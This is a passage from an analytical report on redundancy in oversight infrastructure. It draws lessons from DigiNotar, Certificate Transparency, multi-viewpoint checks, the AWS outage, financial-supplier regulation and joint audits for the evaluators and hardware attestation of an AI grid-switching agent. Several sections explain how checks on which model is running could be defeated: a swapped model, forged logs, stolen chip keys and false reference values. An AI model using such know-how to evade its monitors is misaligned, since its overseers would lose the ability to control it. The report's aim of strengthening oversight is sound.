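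The government had told parliament that its own certificates were subject to stricter security rules. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house (*DigiNotar*, 2011), the Labour MP Pierre Heijnen questioned whether anyone had enforced them. Heijnen said a hearing had shown that PwC, the auditor, tested DigiNotar only against the European standard and reported only to DigiNotar. He added that neither PwC nor OPTA knew of any other audit. If he was right, several layers of oversight depended on one audit, and the stricter rules may never have been enforced.

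### Replacing an authority that the state depends on

By 2 September Fox-IT could no longer rule out that the intruder had also issued false government certificates. In a letter to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), the cabinet explained that it had not stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates at once because government computers used them to identify each other, and a sudden stop could have cut the automatic links between them. Instead, the government took over DigiNotar's operations, with the agreement of the company's American owner, so that customers could move to other authorities in stages.

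Microsoft had a faster timetable and planned to block DigiNotar's certificates on Windows computers on 6 September. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), describes how officials spent the weekend persuading Microsoft to wait. On Monday morning Microsoft agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. This gave Dutch organisations time to replace their certificates, but many Dutch computers went on accepting certificates that the Dutch government had called unreliable.

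The move was slow partly because the government, as Dirkx found, had no overview of how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or what they were for. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. Seven teams of specialists stood ready to help municipalities that could not manage the change themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* cites a press report that the government was telling citizens to go back to pen and paper. In October an opposition MP said the tax service would still depend on DigiNotar's certificates well into 2012.

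The Netherlands could turn to other certificate authorities, which took on DigiNotar's customers fairly smoothly. But for a few days it was unclear whether those authorities were safe. The hacker claimed to have broken into four more authorities, and GlobalSign, one of those he named, stopped issuing certificates while it investigated. If he had broken into the authorities the Dutch were moving to, the Dutch might have had to move again.

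The Dutch Safety Board found that public bodies had never planned for a certificate provider becoming untrustworthy, Computable reported. *DigiNotar* (van der Meulen, 2013) lists the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage among the weaknesses that let a problem grow into a disaster. The Netherlands seems to have learned only part of this lesson. When the Dutch state decided in 2021 to stop issuing public web certificates under its own system, the national cybersecurity centre advised organisations to choose "one or more" other suppliers, so an organisation could follow the advice and still have only one (NCSC, *PKIoverheid stopt met webcertificaten*, 2021).

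DigiNotar was small enough to close, but Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and an intruder had also broken into its partners' systems in March 2011. ENISA thought certificate authorities of that size might be too large to fail. KPMG may have been in the same position when American prosecutors decided not to put it on trial.

### Public logs and the rule of two or three receipts

Google could have stopped the attack sooner if it had known that DigiNotar's systems had issued a certificate in Google's name. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after the break-in, makes such certificates public.

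Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the details to several public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate, and the authority includes the receipts in the certificate. Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks enough receipts. Website owners can watch the logs, or pay someone to watch them, and report any certificate they did not request.

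The logs are designed to make it hard to alter old entries unnoticed. A log computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each certificate. It then hashes these fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. Changing any certificate would change that final hash. To show that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the log's operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, and halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

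Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets the number of receipts that a certificate must contain:

| Certificate lifetime | Receipts from different logs | Different log operators |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 2 | At least 2 |
| More than 180 days | 3 | At least 2 |

Extra receipts protect a certificate against the loss of a log. When Chrome checks a certificate, at least one of its logs must still be in good standing, but the others may have retired. A certificate with two receipts can therefore survive the retirement of one log, and a certificate with three can survive the retirement of two. Longer-lived certificates need more receipts because their logs have more time to retire. The three-receipt rule for these certificates will soon matter less, because the maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027.

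Requiring two operators protects against losing several logs at once, which could happen if a single operator ran them all and had a serious accident or left the business. The rule also makes it harder to hide a certificate. Hardenize (2021), a company that monitors website security, points out that an authority and two log operators would have to collude to produce a certificate that has its receipts but never becomes public. If the authority ran one of the logs itself, it would need to collude with only one other operator.

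Until 2022, Chrome required one of the receipts to come from a log that Google ran. O'Brien (2022) explained in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that Google introduced this rule when the system was new and nobody knew how reliable other logs would be. The rule also gave Google a copy of every certificate. But if Google's logs had all failed, no authority could have issued a new certificate that Chrome would accept. Hardenize called Google "a single point of failure for the entire Web PKI" (the system of keys and certificates).

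Google dropped the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. By then logs had become more reliable, and Chrome had begun to check a sample of the receipts that browsers encounter to see whether the certificates appear in the logs. At first this covered only people who already shared data with Google, because the receipts reveal which sites someone visits. O'Brien kept the requirement for two operators in case one had a company-wide problem or decided to stop running logs.

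Two operators may still fail together. Hardenize noted in 2021 that most logs ran the same code, so one serious flaw could let an attacker into several of them. Some operators have since adopted newer software, but Chrome's rule doesn't require different operators to run different software. Two operators in the same country could also face the same court order.

Chrome stops enforcing the receipt rule if it has been unable to update its list of approved logs for 70 days. Without this limit, an old copy of Chrome might reject good certificates because its list lacked the newer logs. Google has chosen to keep websites available to people with outdated browsers, even though this leaves them less protected.

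### Checking from five places at once

Public logs can expose a false certificate, but only after an authority has agreed to issue it. An attacker may not need to break into the authority to get one. Network operators largely trust each other's announcements about which internet addresses they can reach, so an attacker can falsely announce a route to a bank's addresses. If the authority's check goes to the attacker's computer, the attacker can supply the random number the authority expects and receive a genuine certificate for the bank's site. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites two such attacks, involving the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer.

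The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, decided that authorities should repeat the check from several places. The rule targets attackers who announce exactly the same block of addresses as the rightful owner. Some networks then send their traffic to the attacker and others to the owner, often depending on which is closer, so a check from another continent may reach the real site and expose the fraud. All 22 authorities that voted supported the change, as did Apple, Google, Mozilla and Opera.

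The authority still makes its own main check, which remote viewpoints must then confirm. If it uses two to five remote viewpoints, at most one may disagree, and if it uses six or more, at most two may. The last column below gives the chance that an attack succeeds after fooling the main check, assuming it has an independent 50% chance of fooling each remote viewpoint.

| In force from | Remote viewpoints | How many the attacker must fool | Chance of success |
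|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | At least 2 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 15 March 2026 | At least 3 | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 4 | 3 of 4 | 31% |
| 15 December 2026 | At least 5 | 4 of 5 | 19% |
| Optional | 6 | 4 of 6 | 34% |

Adding a checker can weaken a system if the quorum is relaxed at the same time. With six viewpoints and two disagreements allowed, the attacker still has to fool only four, but now has six to try. By these figures, an authority that allowed the full two disagreements would need eight viewpoints to do better than it did with five.

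Allowing one disagreement, however, means the authority turns away fewer honest applicants. Suppose each viewpoint has a 1% chance of being out of order. If all five had to agree, the authority would turn away 4.9% of honest applicants. With one disagreement allowed, it turns away about 0.1%.

The schedule also let authorities find out how often honest applicants would fail the remote checks before the rule began to block anyone. From March 2025, authorities had to run the checks but could still issue a certificate if the checks disagreed.

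The other requirements are meant to keep the viewpoints from all being fooled at once. Any two must be at least 500 km apart, so that an authority can't count two machines in one building as separate. Since March 2026, the viewpoints that agree must also lie in the territories of at least two of the five regional bodies that hand out internet addresses. This protects against an attack that misleads most networks in one part of the world. Viewpoints also may not share stored DNS answers, because one false answer could then mislead them all. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely used false DNS answers to redirect users in Iran.

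The rules require viewpoints to be far apart but not separately owned, so an authority could apparently rent all five from one cloud company. That company's failure might then stop or corrupt every check. The remote checks also offer little protection against an attack that misleads the whole internet, so network operators need other defences against that. Nor would the checks have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who controlled the machines that issued the certificates and could have ignored the results.

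### Where the web still depends on a few organisations

The largest certificate authority by number of certificates is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues them free and automatically. In some surveys, more than half of all websites use its certificates, but the share depends heavily on what you count.

Suppose 50 of 100 websites use Let's Encrypt, with certificates that last 90 days and are renewed every 60. The other 50 buy certificates that last 200 days and renew them every 180. Let's Encrypt then has 50% of the websites but issues 75% of the new certificates, because its customers renew three times as often. It also has 57% of the certificates valid on a given day, since old ones overlap with their replacements. A measure based on traffic could produce a different figure, because a few very large sites receive a lot of visits. The share of websites is the most useful measure for judging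 how many sites would have to find another authority if Let's Encrypt closed.

In May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates. A halt like this is much less harmful than what happened to DigiNotar, because existing certificates continue to work. A site that renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days has 30 days to spare, so its visitors would not notice a week-long stoppage. New sites would have to wait or use another certificate authority.

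Shorter lifetimes reduce this margin. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. Someone who steals the key to one can't use it for long, but a site that renews every three days can survive a halt of only about three days. Site owners can protect themselves by setting up a second authority in advance, which is fairly easy because many authorities use the same automated process. They can also publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for their address. Honest authorities have to obey this record, so it should include the backup.

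The organisations that run the root lists would be harder to replace. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists, and each makes its own decisions. Dirkx noted that when a browser maker removes an authority from its list, this has much the same effect for that browser's users as revoking every certificate the authority ever issued. Google also decides which logs count towards Chrome's rule, though it no longer requires one of them to be a Google log.

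This power has been useful because it let browser makers cut off DigiNotar within days, without waiting for a court or DigiNotar's consent. No organisation has comparable power over AI evaluators. Browser makers can also make mistakes, though, and a website has no real alternative if Chrome stops accepting its certificate. Having several root lists gives little protection, because most public sites need to work in all the main browsers, so each browser maker has something close to a veto over an authority's business.

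Browser makers now use this power more gently. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, but would still accept those logged by a cut-off date. Chrome could enforce the cut-off because log receipts are dated. Entrust's customers could keep their existing certificates until they expired, whereas DigiNotar's customers had to replace theirs in a hurry.

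### What the electricity operator could copy

Some of the electricity operator's questions are much like the check on a web address. The operator needs to know whether the model running on the grid is the version the evaluator tested, whether the evaluator signed this report, and whether it has since withdrawn the report. These questions have right answers, and a computer can check them in seconds for almost nothing. Disagreement between two checks suggests that something is wrong, so it makes sense to use several.

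The operator could require every approval to carry receipts from two public registers run by different organisations. Its systems should refuse any approval missing from the registers, unlike DigiNotar's server, which accepted certificates it did not recognise. If someone stole an evaluator's signing key and forged an approval, the evaluator would then see the forgery in the registers and could warn everyone.

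The registers would help much less if the evaluator had approved a system honestly but mistakenly. Certificate logs work because website owners know which certificates they asked for and can recognise a false one. Mistaken AI approvals can't be recognised from a list, so finding one would require someone to examine the system again or an accident to reveal the mistake.

Further examinations also take far more work than further domain checks. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, so five like it would take about two and a half years. The evaluators might still all run the same tests. Keeping them 500 km apart would not prevent that, and nobody has yet worked out a comparable minimum for how much their test methods should differ.

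The operator should be especially wary of copying the rule that one of five may disagree. When one viewpoint can't confirm a web address, the cause is often an ordinary network problem, so the authority loses little by ignoring it. An evaluator that objects alone may be the only one to have found a real fault. Suppose each of five evaluators has an 80% chance of missing a fault that is hard to find, independently of the others. If any of them can stop the deployment, the fault gets through 33% of the time. If four of the five approvals are enough, it gets through 74% of the time.

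The Dutch experience of replacing DigiNotar applies more directly. The operator should keep a list of every system that relies on each approval, which the Dutch government did not have. It should also plan for a much longer handover than a website needs, since a website can often get a new certificate within minutes. If the old approval lapsed at once and a new evaluator needed eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, the operator's staff would have to schedule switching by hand until the new evaluator finished.

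## Chips and clouds that AI oversight depends on

A receipt from two public registers shows the electricity operator that an evaluator approved a particular version of the switching agent. But the agent runs in a rented data centre, so the operator can't tell from the receipt which version is giving orders today. The agent's own log is weak evidence because, as Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, the software whose integrity is in question writes it. If someone swapped the model, the log could be complete, correctly signed and wrong. The operator needs evidence the software can't alter, and attestation gets it from the hardware.

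### How attestation works

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the evaluator finishes its tests, it computes a hash of the approved model and the software around it. The value that an approved system should produce is called the reference value.
3. Each time the computer starts, it hashes every piece of software before running it and folds the result into a protected register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). Changing or reordering any piece changes the final value.
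4. A separate program, the verifier, sends the chip a random number.
5. The chip signs the register's value together with that number.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the register's value with the reference value.
7. The operator's control system accepts switching orders only if all three checks succeed.

The random number prevents an attacker from recording a good reply, swapping the model, and then replaying the recorded reply. The chip can also sign a hash of a switching order together with the register's value, which ties the order to that state of the machine.

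Sokolov tried this with a security chip emulated in software. The verifier accepted an unchanged system, flagged a changed model hash, and rejected both an old reply and a forged record of what the agent had done. The test shows that the messages work together, but it doesn't show that real hardware would withstand an attack, because the chip was emulated and the hash was a stand-in for a real model's.

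Attestation also requires the operator to trust three things. The first is the maker's keys, because a thief who had them could sign a false statement about any software. The second is the verifier, which could report a match where there was none. The third is the reference value. If the developer supplies the value for a version it patched after the evaluator finished, every signature will be genuine, but the operator will be running a model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

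The measurement must also include the model. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this today. If the computer measures only its startup software, someone could replace the model without changing the register.

Two auditors who rely on the same chipmaker's attestation share a trust anchor, even if their tests are very different. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone runs an unsafe model under a false attestation. Hiring a third auditor who relies on the same attestation might cut the chance of missing a fault in the approved model from 4% to 0.8%, but it would not reduce the 1% risk, because all three auditors would have tested the approved model rather than the one running.

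The 1% figure is invented, but the risk is real. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have repeatedly defeated the hardware protections of leading chip companies, sometimes on small budgets. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, although they can fix some flaws in the built-in software. Everyone who relied on the faulty design would lose their assurance at the same time, and restoring it could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

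### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, when neither trusts the other's chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job. (Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a co-author.)

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in July 2025 |
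|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they ran | Versions exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development |
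| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, and needs little new technology |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Already exists, but others can't easily check the findings |

The sensors can reveal undeclared work through power use. If a developer's declared work should have used 60% of a data centre's power but the meters show 90%, somebody has run something else. The taps and sensors have an advantage over attestation because they are separate devices, so their designers can concentrate on security, whereas the maker of an AI chip also has to make it fast and get it to market.

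The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much. A whistleblower programme fails if everyone who knows about the violation is loyal to the violator, and interviews fail if those people lie well. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based layers, the taps and the sensors until they improve substantially.

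The paper describes the six layers as "largely independent", but some clearly share weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The taps and the sensors may both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect. Suppose each layer misses a violation 30% of the time. If all six are independent, they all miss it 0.3⁶ = 0.07% of the time. If the layers in each of the paper's three groups (on the chip, attached to the chip, and based on people) always fail together, the rate is 0.3³ = 2.7%, or 37 times as high. That is still far better than one layer, and it suggests developing one good layer in each group before perfecting a second in any.

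Confidential computing is a chip feature that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. It lets an outside evaluator test a model without being able to copy it, and the developer can't see the tests. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. It could let a second evaluator check a model without holding another copy of the developer's secrets, but the developer and the evaluator would both have to trust the chip.

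The proposal concerns thousands of chips running for months, so the operator can't simply copy it for one agent, but it can use the idea of checking the same fact in a way that doesn't depend on the chip maker. An evaluator could keep a sealed copy of the approved model on another maker's hardware, feed it a random sample of the agent's recent inputs, and compare its answers with the agent's. If a swapped model would answer 5% of inputs noticeably differently, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those inputs.

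The comparison has to allow for harmless differences, because models often choose their words partly at random and chips that add numbers in a different order can round them differently. The comparison would probably miss a model altered to misbehave only in one rare situation. Attestation would catch that change, since altering any part of the model changes its hash. The two checks therefore complement each other better than two attestations would.

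### How an empty address record stopped a thousand companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one of its databases in northern Virginia became unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how three backup copies of a program failed to prevent this.

The program keeps the database's entry in the domain name system up to date so that other computers can find the database. AWS ran three copies of the program independently in separate zones, and any of them could do the job. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted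 the list now in use, leaving the database with no address. None of the three copies could repair the system after the deletion, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

AWS restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database. When the database came back, so many requests had piled up that this system failed, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from such a failure.

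Automatic health checks then made things worse by testing new servers before their network connections were ready, marking healthy machines as failed, and taking them out of service. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity these checks can remove. The operator needs a similar precaution if it lets an automatic check stop the switching agent, because a broken verifier could otherwise halt every copy at once.

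The AWS outage hit more than 1,000 companies, according to *What caused the AWS outage* (2025), a BBC article reprinted in The Star. Those affected included Snapchat, Zoom, the British tax authority and the banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Most were connected only by their use of AWS. Users also reported problems with the AI services Claude and Perplexity, according to TechCentral.ie's *AWS outage disrupts thousands of websites, apps, services*. An evaluator that stored its transcripts with AWS and used Claude to grade them might have lost access to both that morning.

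Customers who had copies of their database in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. But some customers of another AWS service could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the login process called a system in Virginia. To find a dependency like this, an evaluator has to ask the supplier, or switch off the Virginia connection in a drill and see what stops, because a list of where its servers are won't show it.

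### Suppliers that financial regulators watch

Financial regulators have gone further than most in identifying suppliers whose failure would spread. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors use these to look for critical suppliers, in two stages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numbers for the first stage, which counts only services that support a firm's critical or important functions. A supplier has to meet all of these tests:

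| What supervisors ask | What the supplier must meet |
|---|---|
| How much of the sector uses it? | In at least one category of firm, such as banks or insurers, its clients make up at least 10% of the firms and hold at least 10% of the assets |
| Do important banks use it? | Its clients include one bank of global importance, three of national importance, or one with an especially high national score |
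| Do other important institutions use it? | Its clients include one systemic exchange, clearing house or similar body, or three other systemic institutions |
| Can clients replace it? | In at least one category, 10% of firms have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move |

In the second stage, supervisors judge how badly a failure would disrupt clients, whether those clients depend on each other, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. The last row of the table is the most useful for AI oversight because it covers spare capacity and the difficulty of moving to another supplier.

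The first designations came on 18 November 2025. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, names 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data-centre company Equinix, the software company SAP and the data provider Bloomberg. It also includes Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an evaluator, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or the chip company Nvidia.

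The list doesn't explain why some companies are missing, but the way supervisors compiled it may be part of the reason. They started from the contracts in firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A bank that rents Nvidia chips through Microsoft may have a contract only with Microsoft. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the registers might not fully capture suppliers further down the chain.

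The security company CrowdStrike is also missing, although its faulty update in July 2024 crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the crashes cost the 500 largest American companies alone more than $5 billion.

Britain's test is simpler. Under the law's chapter on *Critical third parties*, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it thinks a failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the supplier, and the number and type of firms that use it. The law sets no percentages and doesn't require the Treasury to consider whether substitutes are available. The concern behind the law dates from 2021, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024).

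The Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties, covering technology businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. All four companies are also on the EU's list. The FCA, one of the three regulators involved, states in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that banks and other clients remain responsible for their own contingency plans. Designation can make a supplier more careful, but it doesn't give clients another supplier to move to.

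Both regimes concern finance, so the electricity operator benefits only indirectly, if Amazon or Microsoft becomes more reliable for everyone. But the regimes' tests would also work for AI evaluators. METR has had access to internal models at four of the six companies in the White House accord (67%), well above DORA's 10% threshold. If even one of those four could not find another evaluator with enough capacity, METR would also meet an equivalent of the substitution test.

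The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May that reliance on a few digital platforms and cloud companies could amplify the damage from a single weakness, according to Pakistan Today's *IMF warns AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026). The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) focuses mainly on the risk that attackers could use AI to find a flaw in software that many banks share, and then exploit it at all of them before anyone repairs it. It deals less with banks' dependence on one AI company.

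Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) give the second danger more attention in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note from the following month. They say that a small number of companies supply both frontier AI and critical cloud services, which creates potential single points of failure. They want supervisors to identify the critical suppliers and assess whether others could replace them. They also say that standard measures of dependence on these suppliers barely exist, so regulators may not know where that dependence is worst.

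Customers can also lose a supplier for political reasons. The ESRB reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing American export controls. Anthropic had been letting selected companies use a model with strong hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems. A second data centre would not have helped, because no equipment had failed.

### What power grids and nuclear plants require

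The electricity operator can plan for losing a supplier with the same rule it already uses for its power lines. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid with N components must keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city that uses 180. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. If the city used 240, the remaining two would have to carry 120 each, and their safety equipment would disconnect them too.

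The rule applies again after each failure. When a line fails, the operator has limited time to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another loss. In September 2003 a power line in Switzerland failed, and grid operators did not relieve the overload on a second line in time. The second line failed 24 minutes later, and nearly all of Italy lost power.

N-1 works only if the components fail independently. Some grid operators therefore count two circuits on the same towers as one component, since one storm can bring down both. Nuclear engineers distinguish three kinds of protection. Redundancy means having more than one of the same component, such as two identical pumps. Diversity means having a backup that works differently, so that one design fault can't disable both. Physical separation means putting distance or a barrier between the components, so that one fire or flood can't reach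 both.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows why a safety system needs all three. It had thirteen emergency diesel generators, but after the 2011 tsunami only one could still supply power. Three were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the others relied on. These survived, but the flood had wrecked the switchboards that connected two of them to the plant. The engineers had varied how the generators were cooled but had left other essential equipment where the same wave could reach it.

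AWS had redundancy and separation because it ran three copies of its program in three zones. It lacked diversity because all three ran the same code and could interfere with each other. Two AI evaluators in different cities also lack diversity if they use the same test suite.

### Removing one supplier at a time

Suppose the operator has taken the obvious precautions. Two evaluators have access to the model, and each approval needs receipts from two public registers. Only two such registers exist. The agent runs in one cloud, on one maker's chips. Both evaluators keep their tools and records in that cloud and use the same language model to grade transcripts. The operator can now consider what would happen if each supplier were lost in turn.

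| Supplier removed | What happens | Do the checks survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | The other continues, if it has time to do the work of both | Yes |
| One register | Existing approvals stay valid, but a new version can't collect two receipts | Until the next update |
| The grading model | People have to read the transcripts | Yes, but slowly |
| The chip maker's attestation | The operator can't confirm which model is running | No |
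| The cloud | The agent stops, and neither evaluator can reach its tools or records | No |
| The developer | Nobody can repair the agent, and both evaluators may lose access | No |

The second evaluator protects only against the loss of the first. The registers are easy to fix. The operator needs three of them to collect two receipts after losing one, by the k + f rule for missing auditors. The cloud problem takes more work. The operator could require one evaluator to keep its tools, its records and the sealed copy of the model with another cloud company, which would avoid running the whole agent twice. That copy could also be used to compare answers if attestation failed.

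A single evaluator can do the comparison, but it needs a copy of the model that works without the developer's servers. Developers guard their models closely, so this may be the hardest item to negotiate. Moving to another developer's model would be slow because evaluators would have to examine it from the beginning. If the developer disappears, the realistic backup is the operator's own staff, who can schedule switching by hand. They provide diversity in the sense used in nuclear safety, since they don't rely on a model, a cloud or an attestation.

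Crossing out suppliers tests only what happens when one stops responding. The operator should go through the table again and suppose that each supplier keeps working but gives wrong answers. A chip maker whose keys had been stolen would still pass the operator's checks. AWS had a milder version of this problem during its outage. It had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system didn't respond. The system instead responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site turned away legitimate customers who wanted to report problems. A spare that takes over after a failure is enough when a supplier stops responding, but to catch wrong answers the operator needs a second source that it continuously compares with the first.

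After any loss, the operator has less margin until it finds a replacement, as the grid operators did in 2003. The gap lasts much longer for evaluators. If replacing one takes eleven weeks, and each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, there is about a 1% chance that the second becomes unavailable before the replacement is ready. That risk may be acceptable if the two are independent, but if both use the same cloud, the event that removed the first has probably removed the second too.

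The operator should also check whether its manual backup depends on the same cloud as the agent. During the AWS outage, people who rang companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. If the operator's repair crews report their positions through a service in the agent's cloud, the control room could lose the agent and contact with the crews at once. The operator should give the crews radios and keep a printed copy of the day's switching schedule in the control room.

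## Ways to divide oversight among several auditors and a supervisor

If the switching agent fails, the electricity operator's staff can take over with radios and a printed schedule. Nobody can replace an auditor that quickly, so the operator has to decide in advance how its auditors will divide the work. A contract that calls for "two auditors" could mean any of several arrangements, most of which financial auditors have tried.

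| Arrangement | How it works | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint audit | Two firms divide the work, review each other's files and sign one report | Some missed faults, and the loss of one firm | Only one firm directly examines most parts | Higher fees, by 10–50% on common estimates |
| Shared audit | A smaller firm does part of the work for a larger one, which alone signs | A shortage of trained successors | The larger firm's mistakes | Coordination |
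| Compulsory rotation | A new firm takes over after a fixed term | Blind spots and friendships that last for years | Faults that do harm before the change | Each new firm has to learn the system |
| Repeated sample | A second team reruns a random part of the tests | Careless or dishonest work | Rare mistakes, and faults that no test looked for | Depends on the size of the sample |
| Specialists under a lead auditor | The lead auditor hires experts for what it can't judge itself | Missing skills | The lead auditor's own mistakes | More people with access to secrets |
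| Standby auditor | Another firm has a contract, cleared staff and a secure system ready | The loss of the main auditor | Faults that the main auditor missed | A retainer |

A joint audit gives less protection than two complete audits. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes it from a "double audit", in which two firms each do all the work. Suppose each firm in a joint audit misses 20% of the faults in its own part, and the other firm's review catches 30% of those. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of faults. Two complete audits with independent errors would miss 4%, but would cost twice as much as one.

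The operator could combine the two approaches by having both evaluators run every test for dangerous switching orders and divide the remaining tests between them. If the tests for dangerous switching orders make up a fifth of the work, the total would be 120% of one evaluation, plus the time for reviewing each other's files. The pair would miss 4% of the faults that could kill a repair crew (11% if half of each evaluator's misses are shared) and 14% of other faults.

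Rotation brings in a fresh auditor without paying two at once. Large British companies must invite bids for their audit every ten years and change firms after 20, according to the *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. AI changes too fast for terms of that length. Even with yearly rotation, a faulty agent could run for months before a new evaluator looked at it. Rotation also removes the people who know the system best, so South African law doesn't let a company with two auditors replace both in the same year.

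Rerunning a random sample of an evaluator's tests is a good way to expose careless work. If the evaluator botched 20 of its 200 tests, a second team that reran 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one botched test. If the evaluator botched only one test, the chance would be 10%. The second team should therefore rerun every test in which a mistake could lead to a death, and sample the rest.

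Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontractors or consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. The operator's lead evaluator could hire a power engineer, for example. But the lead evaluator could leave the engineer's warning about a switching order out of the report, so the contract should let specialists publish a dissent.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. *Joint Audit in France* (2022), by H3C, then the French audit regulator, explains how the audit firms share the work. H3C presumes that a split of hours and fees is balanced up to 60–40 and unbalanced beyond 70–30. The firms adjust the split regularly so that each gets to know the whole company. If they disagree about the accounts, their report gives both opinions.

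Two auditors who signed the same audit report were not always independent of each other. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite a 1993 report that found that, at a fifth of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession banned the practice that year. An operator that hires two evaluators should likewise check that neither owns or controls the other.

Denmark required two auditors for listed companies from 1930 until the end of 2004, but its law did not specify how they should share the work. H3C cites a survey in which one firm received over 80% of the fees in more than half of the audits. A firm left with such a small share can't do much to challenge its partner. Denmark repealed the rule because it considered the costs unnecessarily high and assumed that a single auditor would have a better overall view.

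The French rule seems to have kept more firms in the market. In 2018 the Big Four and the French firm Mazars together earned 88% of the audit fees from public interest entities, each earning between 13.6% and 22.3%. The Big Four's share was therefore between 66% and 74%, compared with 91% in Britain in 2024. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, one study found that France and Denmark were the only countries where concentration fell significantly after Andersen's collapse.

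It is much less clear whether joint audits catch more errors. Researchers can't observe missed errors directly, so many look at "abnormal accruals", the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence of better quality. Studies of Denmark and one that matched French companies with German ones found no effect. Swedish companies with two auditors had better accounts, but they had chosen joint audits and may have been more careful to begin with.

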